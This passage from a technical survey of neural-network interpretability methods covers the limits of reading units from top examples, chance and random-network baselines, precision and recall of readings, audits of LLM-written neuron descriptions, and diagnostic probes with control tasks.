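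A high false-positive rate makes counts based on inspection alone hard to interpret. Kementchedjhieva and Lopez saw meaningful patterns in about one in six of their LSTM's units. Single annotators here found patterns in random sentences at a higher rate, although the two tasks are too different to compare directly.

Studies of vision networks have tested readers more strictly by asking them to predict how a unit will respond. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel recruited more than 1,900 people to judge 767 units from nine networks. Participants saw nine images that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new images activated it more. When the new images came from the extremes of the unit's range, participants were right about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

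Accuracy fell sharply when the researchers used slightly less extreme images. Even an image that activated the unit more strongly than 99% of the dataset was much harder to recognise. These images didn't seem to belong to a separate group, since the units' activations tapered off smoothly. People had learned what the top of the range looks like, which told them little about the rest. The units that were easiest to predict at the extremes were not reliably the easiest in the harder tests.

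Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found that even the 80% figure overstated how well participants understood the units. They repeated the test on two of the networks, replacing the strongly activating images with ones from the middle of the activation range, which reveal almost nothing about the unit. Scores should have dropped to 50%, but they were 60.0% for one network and 53.6% for the other. Participants could often rule out an answer because it resembled the weakly activating images, without knowing what the unit responded to. The first network had originally scored higher, 83% to 80%, but when these new scores are used as baselines, the second was further above its baseline.

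Colin and colleagues then ran a harder test on six vision models, using atoms from sparse autoencoders. Some participants clicked where they expected an atom to be active in a new image, and others described the atom in their own words and rated their confidence. After quality checks, the analysis included 377 people. Participants were most confident about DINOv2's atoms, but that model came last in both click accuracy and agreement between descriptions, so confidence in a reading is poor evidence that it is correct.

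Comparable tests on text are rare and much smaller. In *SAEExplainer* (2026), three people read a description of an atom and two similar texts, then chose the text that activated the atom. They were right for an average of 43.67 atoms out of 50 with descriptions from the best method and 31.67 with those from another method, compared with 25 expected from guessing. A good description can help people make predictions, but this test did not measure how well they predict from the examples alone.

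Language models now write many descriptions of atoms, and they make mistakes too. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) classify these mistakes for a set of 16,384 atoms. A description may miss something the examples share, either in form, such as a prefix, or in context, such as a topic or tone. Sometimes the examples have no coherent pattern, so any specific description is wrong. Kim and colleagues use agreement between several models as a sign of reliability, but caution that the models may share biases.

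An accurate description of an atom's examples can still be too broad, because the list leaves out similar text that doesn't activate the atom. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, gave a language model an atom's top examples, asked it to write ten more texts like them, and counted how many activated the atom. They focused on 1,347 transformer atoms that had scored at least 0.9 on an automated test of interpretability. Of these, 82 activated on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer.

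Most of the new texts that failed to activate the atom were good imitations. Annotators who didn't know which texts were which rated 79% of them as indistinguishable from the atom's real examples, compared with 83% for other real examples. Only about 6% of these atoms failed badly, but nothing in their examples would have revealed the problem. Tian and colleagues also found that larger dictionaries had less reliable atoms on average.

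### What probably carries over to recurrent networks

Nobody seems to have repeated the BERT study on a recurrent network. Paulo and colleagues tested whether interpretability tools for transformers also work on Mamba and RWKV, but they did not test searching for top examples.

Two of the three causes should apply to recurrent networks with little change, because corpora differ in the same ways whichever network processes them, and the same people read the lists of examples. Clustering is also likely, since a search for neighbouring states in translation models returned similar uses of the same word. Choosing matches by several units at once, as LSTMVis does, would not prevent a false reading, because the matches could still come from a single cluster that happens to suit the corpus.

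Individual LSTM units might still do better than random directions, because the gates act on each unit separately. The entries of a Gated DeltaNet matrix don't have their own gates, so they may be closer to BERT's neurons in this respect. Running the same blinded comparison on an LSTM would show whether its units do better, and would take fairly little work.

The closest evidence from a recurrent network comes from Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*. They rebuilt Imaginet, the caption model that Kádár and colleagues had studied, with 1,024 GRU units in each pathway. They compared the five-word sequences in the corpus that most activated a unit with sequences they constructed by adjusting the words step by step to raise the activation. On average, the constructed sequences produced significantly higher activations.

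Constructed sequences also changed some of the readings. One unit in the textual pathway's output layer scores "race" as the next word. Its best match in the corpus was "finish line at a horse", which suggests horse racing. The constructed sequence combined words for horse riding and motorcycles and raised the activation from 9.45 to 13.32, so the corpus search had found only part of what the unit responds to.

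The corpus also gave a misleading impression of the visual pathway. Its best matches contained words such as "a" and "and" because real captions do, but the constructed sequences rarely included them. The pathway seems to ignore these words, which no list of real captions could have shown. But the examples all come from output units. For the GRU layer, Poerner and colleagues reported only that constructed inputs activated groups of units more strongly.

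In *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023) conclude that the words that activate a neuron most are a poor guide to what it encodes. For each of 924 BERT neurons, they optimised an input vector to activate the neuron, without requiring the vector to match a real word. The average activation was 42.5 for these vectors and 1.3 for the most activating real words, about 3% as much.

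That conclusion depends on whether activity that no word can produce is relevant. The optimised vectors were far from every word in the vocabulary, so BERT would never receive them in normal use. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* describes a related problem in vision, where the calculated best input for a neuron that responds to images of random noise may be a plain grey square. A large gap between real and constructed inputs shows that the corpus doesn't cover a neuron's full range, but it doesn't prove that a reading fails on real text.

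*Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019) cites evidence that interpretable units matter no more to a network's performance than other units, which is another reason to be careful with single units. The paper therefore analyses the whole hidden state.

A more recent false reading came from how researchers trained and measured a network. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Mambas Selective Gate in Financial Markets* (2026) withdraws an earlier finding about a six-layer Mamba model. The original analysis found 251 features with mixed meanings in an early layer and 66 with a single meaning in the last, which suggested that the model gradually separated concepts. But the original set-up leaked information and gave the model extra training signals, and the analysis sorted features into types with arbitrary cut-offs. When the leak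 was closed and a continuous measure replaced the cut-offs, almost no features in any layer had a single meaning.

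## Checking a reading against baselines and new text

A consistent list of matches can arise by chance, from a few words that the matches happen to share, or from regularities present in the network before training. Even if these explanations are ruled out, the reading may describe only the examples that suggested it. Checking for chance takes a few minutes of arithmetic, while testing a reading on new text requires labelling that text, so it makes sense to start with the quicker checks and stop as soon as a reading fails.

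### Matches that arise by chance

Suppose a search in the style of LSTMVis selects ten units and counts a stretch of text as a match if at least seven of them are on. Suppose also that each unit is on in 20% of stretches, independently of the others. The probability that exactly $k$ of the ten are on is

$$P(X = k) = \binom{10}{k}\, 0.2^{k}\, 0.8^{10-k}$$

Adding this up for $k$ from 7 to 10 gives 0.000864, so a million stretches would contain about 860 matches by chance alone. If each unit is on only 5% of the time, the expected number falls to 0.08. The table gives the expected number of chance matches per million stretches.

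| Units shared | Each on 20% of the time | 10% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or more | 864 | 9.1 | 0.08 |
| 8 or more | 78 | 0.37 | 0.002 |
| 9 or more | 4.2 | 0.009 | 0.00002 |

LSTMVis shows the best 50 matches. If each unit is on 20% of the time, all 50 could be stretches that share at least eight of the ten units by chance. Raising the threshold makes each unit active less often, which sharply reduces the number of chance matches.

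Real units are correlated, however. If the ten units formed five pairs and the two units in each pair always switched together, a match would need at least four pairs to be on. A million stretches would then contain about 6,700 chance matches, nearly eight times as many as independent units would produce. Correlation is likely here because the search selected these units for being on together in the seed phrase.

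A baseline made from the network's own activations is therefore better than the formula. One option is to shift each unit's activations along the text by a different random distance, wrapping the end around to the start, and repeat the search. Each unit is still on as often and for as long as before, but its timing no longer lines up with that of the other units. If the original search finds far more matches than the search on shifted activations, the units tend to switch on together, though not necessarily for the reason the reading gives.

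To test a reading, a researcher can randomly pick other sets of ten units with similar activity rates, or other seed phrases, and run the same search on each. This preserves the correlations between units. Someone who doesn't know which search produced which list of matches then reads all the lists. In BERT, readers found a clear pattern for random directions about as often as for neurons, so a clear pattern is weak evidence for a reading without this comparison.

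Trying many readings also produces false positives. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found brain regions whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because it tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. The 2025 paper reproduces the effect with a BERT model with random weights. After it processed 300 sentences from film reviews, some components of its activations correlated with whether the review was positive, at the usual 5% significance level.

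Someone who tests 650 units against a concept at the 5% significance level should expect about 32 to pass by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, so each unit would have to pass at about 0.008%. Informal searches count too, so a researcher who tries 40 seed phrases and reports the most convincing one has run 40 tests.

### Matches that share recent words

A match can be far from random and still reveal nothing about a concept, because recurrent networks tend to reach similar states after the same few words. In 2004, Tiňo, Čerňanský and Beňušková, in *Markovian Architectural Bias of Recurrent Neural Networks*, explained why this happens even without training. Let $f_s(x)$ be the state that a network reaches from state $x$ after the input $s$. If the weights are small, as they usually are when training begins, every input brings any two states closer together:

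$$\lVert f_s(x) - f_s(y) \rVert \le C\, \lVert x - y \rVert, \qquad C < 1$$

If two texts end in the same $r$ inputs, each of those inputs multiplies the distance between their states by at most $C$. For $d$ units with activations between 0 and 1, the final distance is at most $C^r \sqrt{d}$. With 16 units and $C = 0.5$, for example, the states can be up to 4 apart before the shared words, but no more than 0.5 apart after three of them and 0.004 after ten. A state's nearest neighbours will therefore often come from places where the text has just contained the same words.

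*Recurrent Neural Networks with Small Weights Implement Definite Memory Machines* proves that a machine that remembers only a fixed number of recent inputs can approximate a recurrent network with small weights as closely as desired, however long the sequence.

Tiňo and colleagues measured how well a network can predict with this bias alone. They ran sequences through untrained networks of 16 units, sorted the states into up to 300 clusters, and counted which symbols followed each cluster. They compared the resulting predictions with those of trained networks and of a Markov model, which predicts from the last few symbols and looks further back only where that helps. One sequence recorded changes in a chaotic laser's intensity, and the other came from an artificial language with nested pairs of symbols, like brackets. In the table, 0 means perfect prediction and 1 is the score for giving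 all symbols equal probability.

| Sequence | Untrained network, clustered | Markov model | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Nested symbols | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.52 |

On the laser data, training improved predictions only a little over the untrained states. Someone who clustered the trained network's states and found that they predicted the next symbol well might have credited training with structure that was mostly there from the start. Training made a real difference on the nested symbols, which require longer memory. It closed roughly four fifths of the gap to the best possible score of about 0.48. Tiňo and colleagues recommend always comparing a trained network with both of the simpler predictors.

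The bound applies less well to a trained LSTM, because a cell such as Karpathy and colleagues' quotation cell can keep two states different through dozens of identical characters. Shared recent words are therefore a good default explanation, but it doesn't hold for some units.

Larger weights can create the opposite problem, in which nearby states later produce different outputs. Kolen's *Fool's Gold* (1994) criticised researchers who grouped a network's states into clusters and treated each cluster as one state of a finite-state machine. He built a three-unit network that receives no input and outputs A or B depending on the sign of its first unit. He started it from a thousand states within 0.01 of a central point. By the seventh step some of them gave A and others B, and after 50 steps they had spread over the whole region the network can reach.

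In automata theory, two states are equivalent only if they lead to the same outputs for every possible future input. Similar activity at one step doesn't guarantee this. A researcher can check matches against this stricter standard by giving the network the same continuation after the seed phrase and after each match, then comparing its predictions over the next several words.

Kolen also showed that the observer's way of measuring can add apparent structure. Suppose an observer notes at regular intervals whether a spot on a spinning wheel is on the left or the right. Each run of "right" is followed by a run of "left" of almost the same length, so describing the sequence requires a grammar that can match two counts. If the observer divides the same wheel into three regions, the description requires an even more powerful grammar. The activation threshold in a search also divides a continuous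 state into regions, which is another reason to repeat a search at several thresholds, especially if the reading involves counting or nesting.

Kádár and colleagues used a regression to separate what a unit represents from what recent words already reveal. For each grammatical role $r$, such as the object of a preposition, the regression gives the word at step $t$ a score:

$$\text{score}_r(t) = \sum_i \beta_{r,i}\, h_{t,i} + \sum_g \gamma_{r,g}\, n_{t,g} + b_r$$

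Here $h_{t,i}$ is the activation of unit $i$, and $n_{t,g}$ is 1 if the word or short phrase $g$ occurs at a particular position in a window of up to four recent words. The regression learns the weights $\beta$, $\gamma$ and $b$. A unit should receive a large weight only if it improves the prediction of the role beyond what those words alone allow. For each role, the authors examined the five units with the largest weights, positive or negative.

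Some of these units seem to carry information forward. One unit in the visual pathway that helped to identify objects of prepositions was most active after phrases such as "several bunches of" and "in front of", before the object appeared. Others looked purely lexical, such as a unit for possessives that responded to "his", "her" and "their", and a unit for numbers that responded to "two" and "three".

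A likely reason is that the regression can use one weight for such a unit instead of one for each word. If the fitting procedure penalises large weights, as many do, it will favour the unit even though the words contain the same information. A stricter test would fit the words alone first, then add the unit and check whether predictions improve on unseen text.

For their other control, Kádár and colleagues removed word order by replacing the GRU in the visual pathway with a sum of word vectors. They compared how strongly each version's sentence representation depended on individual words by deleting a word and recording how much the final vector changed. In the original model, word identity explained 48% of the variation in these changes in the visual pathway and 38% in the textual pathway. Adding the word's position and grammatical role improved the prediction more for the GRU than for the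 sum. The effect of a word in the GRU therefore varies with context, though much of the effect in the visual pathway depends on the word alone.

For a bottom-up search, an ordinary text search can serve as a quick version of this control. If most matches end in "of the", a researcher can find every "of the" in the corpus and count how often the selected units are on. If the units are on nearly every time, regardless of the preceding text, those two words are enough to explain the matches. If they are on only when the phrase is inside a quotation, that supports the reading that they track quotations.

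### What untrained networks already show

In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) measured how much grammatical information a classifier can extract from an untrained LSTM. The classifier received the state at one word and predicted either the word's part of speech, from 45 options, or its supertag, a detailed description of how the word combines with others, from 1,327. A baseline gave each word the tag it had most often in the training data. The table gives percent accuracy for the untrained network's first layer and for the best layer of any trained network.

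| Task | Share of labelled data used | Most common tag | Untrained LSTM | Best trained LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 100% | 89.9 | 93.7 | 97.0 |
| Part of speech | 10% | 88.6 | 90.5 | 96.1 |
| Part of speech | 1% | 81.8 | 74.5 | 94.8 |
| Supertag | 100% | 71.6 | 85.4 | 93.1 |
| Supertag | 10% | 68.3 | 77.0 | 90.1 |
| Supertag | 1% | 62.3 | 60.9 | 83.9 |

With all the labelled data, the untrained network improved on the simple baseline by more than half as much as the best trained network did, and it beat networks trained to reproduce their input. But with 1% of the data, it fell below the simple baseline, while the best trained network lost only 2 points on parts of speech and 9 on supertags.

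Zhang and Bowman suspected that the classifier was recovering the neighbouring words from the untrained state and memorising which tags went with which combinations. To test this, they trained classifiers to identify a nearby word from the state, and these did better on the untrained networks than on any trained one. Training seems to discard some of the exact wording in favour of information that is easier to use.

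The network's initialization helps explain why this information is mostly local. Its weights started as random values between −0.1 and 0.1 and its biases started at zero, so the gates should start close to 0.5. A cell would then lose about half its content at each step and keep only about a thousandth of it after ten. An untrained network could easily produce matches that share their last two or three words, but it would be unlikely to produce a unit that stays on through a long quotation. Readings that depend on something far back in the text are therefore less likely to be artefacts of the architecture.

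A fair baseline must also receive the same words as the trained network. The best of the trained left-to-right models scored 84.9% on supertags, slightly below the untrained network's 85.4%. But the untrained network processed each sentence in both directions, so its state at each word also depended on later words.

More recent studies have applied the same test to automatic descriptions. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of those models with random weights. A language model then described 100 atoms from each autoencoder, and the researchers scored the descriptions with Paulo and colleagues' marked-token test. For the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped.

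The negative control gave every occurrence of a token a new random vector, so two occurrences of "dog" had unrelated vectors. Scores fell almost to chance. Random networks can therefore produce describable atoms as long as each token always has the same input vector.

Heap and colleagues also measured how an atom's activation is distributed over different tokens. If $p_v$ is the share of its total activation that falls on token $v$, the entropy is

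$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log_2 p_v$$

An atom that responds to a single token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if the atoms there represented more abstract concepts. In the random models it tended to stay low, because most atoms responded to one token or a few. High entropy alone doesn't show that an atom represents an abstract concept, because the negative control also had consistently high entropy, but high entropy together with an accurate description is stronger evidence.

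The random-network baseline shows that a good average score is not evidence of learning. It does not show that the trained network's descriptions are false, since a description such as "responds to the word *dog*" can also be true of a random network. The result varies by setting, however. Random versions scored lower than trained ones in the smaller Pythia models, and earlier studies of one-layer transformers and chess models found clear differences between trained and random networks.

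Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model intact and randomised part of the autoencoder instead. In one version, they gave each atom a fixed random direction to determine which text activates it, and trained only the rest of the autoencoder. In others, they froze the atoms themselves at their random starting points or kept them close to those points. These versions scored 0.87 for description quality, compared with 0.90 for ordinary autoencoders, and 0.69 on a probing test, compared with 0.72. Much of the apparent quality therefore comes from the structure of the model's activations, whichever directions the autoencoder uses.

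A second experiment used data generated from 3,200 known patterns in a space of 100 dimensions. When some patterns were much more common than others, all four types of autoencoder reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true patterns, almost all of them common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. A search based on atoms may therefore miss rare concepts even when the autoencoder reconstructs the state well.

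Each of these baselines tests something different, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends choosing between them deliberately. Randomising all the weights tests whether training matters. Randomising one block tests whether that block is responsible, and comparing checkpoints from earlier in training shows when a pattern appears. Rotating the state at random keeps all its information but mixes the units together, so it tests whether the individual units are special.

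The size of the random weights also matters in a recurrent network. Small weights pull states together, while larger ones can push them apart, as in Kolen's example. Heap and colleagues found that random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones gave results closer to the trained model's than the model's original starting weights did, so it is safer to try both.

Comparing the trained network with several random ones gives a simple significance test. Suppose a researcher runs the whole procedure on 19 randomised copies and scores the clearest reading from each. If training made no difference, the trained network's reading would have a 1 in 20 chance of scoring higher than all 19.

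### Precision and recall on new text

Even if 47 of the top 50 matches for a pattern of units are noun phrases, the pattern may not mark noun phrases in general. For example, the dataset might contain 10,000 noun phrases, of which only 300 show the pattern.

Precision is the share of stretches showing the pattern that also fit the reading. Among the top matches, it is 47 out of 50, or 94%. Recall is the share of stretches fitting the reading that also show the pattern, which is 300 out of 10,000, or 3%. Recall can't be calculated from a list of matches, because the list leaves out the 9,700 noun phrases without the pattern.

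Precision can also drop as the list goes on. If the pattern occurs 400 times in the dataset, including the 300 noun phrases, its overall precision is 75%, not 94%.

Comparing noun phrases that show the pattern with those that don't may suggest a better reading. Suppose 280 of the 300 contain a word such as "very" before an adjective, and the dataset has 320 noun phrases like that. The F1 score combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ into one number that is low if either is low:

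$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

| Reading | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noun phrase | 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Noun phrase with "very" or a similar word | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.78 |

The narrower reading loses a little precision but gains a lot of recall. However, it came from the same dataset that would be used to support it, so a proper test needs text that wasn't used in the search. Barez and colleagues cite recent calls for interpretability claims that others can falsify and reproduce. For a reading, that would mean writing it down, along with the units and threshold, before looking at the new text.

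The test needs a random sample of stretches where the pattern is on, to estimate precision, and another of stretches that fit the reading, to estimate recall. Whoever labels the first sample should not know which stretches show the pattern, so it helps to mix in some that don't. Fifty stretches with the pattern give only a rough estimate of precision. If 47 fit the reading, the true precision could plausibly be anywhere from about 84% to 98%. Some of the new text should come from a different source, since one BERT neuron appeared to represent something different in each type of text.

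Test sets with equal numbers of positive and negative examples can make a reading look much better than it is. Suppose a concept occurs at 1,000 of a million tokens, and a unit is on at 90% of those tokens and 1% of all others. In a balanced test, nearly all the tokens where the unit is on would fit the concept. In ordinary text, the unit would be on at 900 tokens that fit and 9,990 that don't, so its precision would be only about 8%.

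### Auditing descriptions written by language models

In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a transformer, from examples of each neuron's activity. GPT-4 then predicted each neuron's activations from its description alone, and the description's score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) audited 300 descriptions drawn at random from the roughly 1,700 that had scored at least 0.8. For each one, they asked another language model for 20 words or phrases that fitted the description and put them into sentences. They also searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and checked whether it fitted the description.

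On average, neurons were active for 64% of the phrases that fitted their descriptions, and 50% of the text that activated them fitted those descriptions. The mean F1 score was 0.56, compared with 0.00 when neurons were paired with descriptions at random, so the descriptions did contain information. But these were among the best 0.6% of the descriptions, and for many of them, either the neuron was inactive for about half the phrases that fitted or about half the text that activated it didn't fit. One neuron described as responding to days of the week was active for "Wednesday" but not "Thursday" in the test sentences, and also in a sentence about Philadelphia.

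Huang and colleagues swap the noun-phrase example's definitions of precision and recall, because they treat the description as a prediction of the neuron's activity. Later work uses other names for these measures.

| Question | Noun-phrase example | Huang and colleagues | Feldhus and Kopf |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much of the text that activates the unit fits the reading? | Precision | Recall | Coverage |
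| How much of the text that fits the reading activates the unit? | Recall | Precision | Purity |

The last column comes from a survey of automatic descriptions by Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*.

GPT-4's score missed these errors because it relied on only ten examples per neuron, five with the highest activations and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues give the case of a neuron that responds only to "2000" but has the description "2000 and 2001". If one example in a thousand contains "2001", the five random examples have about a 0.5% chance of revealing the error, so the description could easily get a perfect score despite being wrong about one of the two numbers. Among the 300 neurons, the GPT-4 score had a correlation of only −0.1 with F1, although this is partly to be expected when all the scores are above 0.8.

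A reading based on many units should be compared with one based on the same number of random units. When the researchers trained a small classifier to predict from 16 neurons whether text fitted a description, neurons with similar descriptions reached an F1 of 0.73, but 16 random neurons reached 0.69. With one neuron, the gap was much wider, at 0.60 compared with 0.29 for a random one. The audit also tested whether the neurons influenced the model's output as their descriptions implied, and on most tasks they did no better than random neurons.

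Feldhus and Kopf describe a shift since then from describing neurons to describing the atoms of sparse autoencoders. Some newer methods also produce several descriptions for one neuron or atom when it responds to several concepts. Many studies now follow Huang and colleagues in testing text that fits a description as well as text that activates the neuron or atom, and some include near misses that resemble the concept but don't belong to it. Tian and colleagues' test, which used new text generated to resemble an atom's top examples, checks recall, in the sense of the noun-phrase example, without needing a description.

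Work from 2026 has made the scores themselves harder to trust. Korznikov and colleagues' random dictionaries scored well, and van der Ben and colleagues' best-scoring atoms depended heavily on the sample of text.

Feldhus and Kopf point out that a high score is also hard to interpret when one language model tests another's descriptions, because it may reflect either a good description or the testing model's skill at guessing patterns. They consider tests of a description's predictions about the model's output the most rigorous, but most automated measures still check only whether the description correlates with the activations.

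## Probing: starting from a concept and looking for it in the state

A researcher needs text labelled for the concept to measure the precision and recall of a reading. The researcher can also use these labels to train a probe on the hidden states, without searching for matching examples. A probe can find a concept that no single unit tracks. But the probe is itself trained, so a good score may partly reflect what the probe has learned rather than what the network represents.

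### How to train a probe

The researcher first decides what value the concept should have at every step. For line length, the value $y_t$ is the number of characters since the last line break. The network then processes a set of sequences with its weights frozen, and a program stores the hidden state after each step. The simplest probe is a weighted sum of the units:

$$\hat{y}_t = w \cdot h_t + b$$

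Training adjusts the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ to make $\hat{y}_t$ as close to $y_t$ as possible. If the concept has several categories, such as parts of speech, the probe computes one sum for each category and turns the sums into probabilities with softmax. In the earlier two-unit example, weights of 1 and 1 give the quotation value, and weights of 1 and −1 give the parenthesis value.

Finally, the researcher tests the probe on sequences that were not used to train it. Splitting the data by whole sequences is best, because neighbouring steps often have similar states. A random split of single steps would put near-copies of the test states into the training set.

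The label determines what a good probe score means. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, trained probes on LSTMs, GRUs, Mamba models and transformers to predict how deeply brackets were nested. Depth is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones, so a probe could score well on a network that only counts brackets and doesn't remember which types are open, even though "([" and "[(" require different closing brackets. In Python code, deep nesting was so rare that overall accuracy differed by up to 0.55 from balanced accuracy, which gives every depth equal weight.

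*Lost in State Space* (2026) reports that the raw recurrent states of a small pretrained Mamba model were nearly identical for unrelated sentences, which could make probing difficult. Subtracting the average state and rescaling each component before training a probe should help it detect the small differences. It would also be sensible to do this before searching for neighbouring states.

### A GRU that does arithmetic

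Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017), in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers'*, tried both approaches on one network, the best of 20 GRUs they trained. Each GRU had 15 units and was trained to solve arithmetic written out in words, such as "( ten minus ( five plus three ) )". The numbers ranged from −10 to 10, and each network gave its answer after the last symbol. The training expressions contained one, two, four, five or seven numbers. Most of the networks also handled other lengths, up to nine numbers, with errors that grew slowly.

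They considered two strategies for solving an expression from left to right. The recursive strategy works out each bracket separately and keeps the unfinished results on a stack, a list where the last item added is the first removed. The cumulative strategy keeps a running total and adds or subtracts each number as soon as it arrives. It needs a "mode", which specifies whether to add or subtract the next number, and a stack of earlier modes to restore when a bracket closes.

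The strategies predict different values in the middle of an expression. The table shows both applied to one of the paper's examples, "( five minus ( ( two minus three ) plus seven ) )".

| After | Running total | Mode | Result for the current bracket |
|---|---|---|---|
| five | 5 | add | 5 |
| minus | 5 | subtract | 5 |
| two | 3 | subtract | 2 |
| minus | 3 | add | 2 |
| three | 6 | add | −1 |
| ) plus | 6 | subtract | −1 |
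| seven | −1 | subtract | 6 |
| ) ) | −1 | add | −1 |

At "three", for example, the running total is 6, but the recursive strategy has −1. The mode there is "add" because subtracting a subtraction is the same as adding.

Hupkes and colleagues began by plotting all 15 units while the network read three expressions. Units 1 and 12 changed sharply whenever the mode switched from adding to subtracting. Unit 1 had a negative weight in the output layer, while unit 12 hardly affected the answer. Unit 10 may have marked how far a minus sign's effect extended, and the last unit responded to "minus" but seemed to have other functions too. These patterns were suggestive, but the researchers could not tell from them whether the network was computing the mode.

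They then trained linear probes to predict the values that each strategy requires. The probe for the mode was right 98% to 100% of the time on expressions with up to five numbers, and 93% of the time with nine. Across 5,000 expressions with nine numbers, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the true running total and only 0.52 with the recursive results. The network therefore seems to use something close to the cumulative strategy.

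Both strategies give the same values throughout an expression such as ((5 − 3) + 2) − 4, and they always agree at the end. A state that held only the running total would therefore also correlate with the recursive results, so the 0.52 does not mean that the network partly follows the recursive strategy.

The cumulative strategy did not fit perfectly either. A running total should jump at each number and stay constant in between, but the probe's predictions drifted at every symbol. Hupkes and colleagues suggest that the network integrates information more gradually than the cumulative strategy does.

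The fit was also poor on right-branching expressions, such as 5 − (3 − (2 − 1)), where each new bracket opens inside the last. This is surprising because they should be easy for the cumulative strategy. All the brackets close at the end, so the strategy never has to restore an earlier mode. Left-branching expressions, such as ((5 − 3) + 2) − 4, do require this, but the probes did very well on them. The network's own answers were also much worse on right-branching expressions.

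The researchers left the mismatch unexplained. The network may partly rely on a shortcut, applying the latest operator to each number and ignoring the brackets. This always works for left-branching expressions, but in the right-branching example it gives 5 − 3 − 2 − 1 = −1 instead of 3. A probe for the shortcut's total could test this idea, but only after someone has thought of the shortcut.

### The case against inspecting units

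Hupkes and colleagues argue that visual inspection reveals only small parts of what a network does. Nobody can check thousands of examples by eye, so the conclusions are usually qualitative. Inspection is also more likely to find functions that belong to one unit, and it can miss a function spread over several units or a unit with several functions. A probe for line length would work whether the network tracked it in a single unit, like the one Karpathy and colleagues found, or across many. The probe's accuracy would also show how well the network keeps count.

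These are good arguments against looking at a few plots, but they apply less to an automated search. LSTMVis can match several units at once, and a researcher can measure an interpretation's precision and recall over a whole dataset. A probe still has an advantage when a concept is spread across many units, because it can give each unit its own weight.

The main drawback of probes is that they find only what researchers look for. Arithmetic has few sensible strategies, so Hupkes and colleagues could write down two and compare them, but nobody has a complete list of what a language model might represent. Looking at the units of the arithmetic network suggested that one of them might track the scope of a minus sign, which the researchers did not go on to probe.

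### When the probe learns the task itself

A probe trained on enough labelled text can recover words from the state and memorise their parts of speech, as Zhang and Bowman suspected their classifiers did. The probe could then score well even if the network had no representation of nouns or verbs.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measure how much a probe can memorise in this way. A control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random label and uses it each time the word occurs. In "the dog saw the cat", for instance, both occurrences of "the" might get the label "verb", while "dog" gets "number". These labels have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can predict them only by identifying each word and memorising its label. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

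$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control}}$$

If a probe gets 97 of 100 real labels right and 93 of 100 random ones, its selectivity is 4 points. The probe can memorise almost any labels, so its accuracy on the real ones provides little evidence about the network. A probe that gets 97 real labels but only 71 random ones right has a selectivity of 26 points and provides better evidence.

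Hewitt and Liang used ELMo, a language model with two bidirectional LSTM layers, and 45 parts of speech. They compared a linear probe with a neural network that had one hidden layer of 1,000 units. The table also includes an LSTM with random weights.

| States from | Probe | Real labels (%) | Random labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained LSTM | Linear | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| Untrained LSTM | Neural network | 97.1 | 95.5 | 1.6 |
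| ELMo, layer 1 | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | Neural network | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | Linear | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | Neural network | 97.0 | 88.2 | 8.8 |

On layer 1, the neural network probe beats the linear probe by only 0.1 points on the real labels, but by more than 21 on the random ones. Its small advantage on the real labels may therefore come from the probe's capacity. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a probe during training and was the most popular way to limit probes, did not reliably help.

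Selectivity can also change how the layers compare. The linear probe is slightly more accurate on layer 1 than on layer 2, where it is barely more accurate than on the untrained LSTM. But words are hardest to memorise from layer 2. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on layer 1 may get more help from word identity, so higher accuracy there doesn't necessarily mean that layer 1 represents parts of speech better.

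The more powerful probe, a neural network, often labelled names ending in *-s*, such as "Dataproducts", as plural proper nouns, while the linear probe did so much less often. Hewitt and Liang hypothesize that the neural network combined a sign of plurality with a sign of being a name, although the two have no real connection in these words. If so, a powerful probe's labels can reflect distinctions that the probe itself constructed. But a linear probe can miss information. For predicting which word in the sentence each word depends on, a neural network with one hidden layer scored 92.3%, compared with 89.0% for the simpler probe, though its selectivity was slightly negative.

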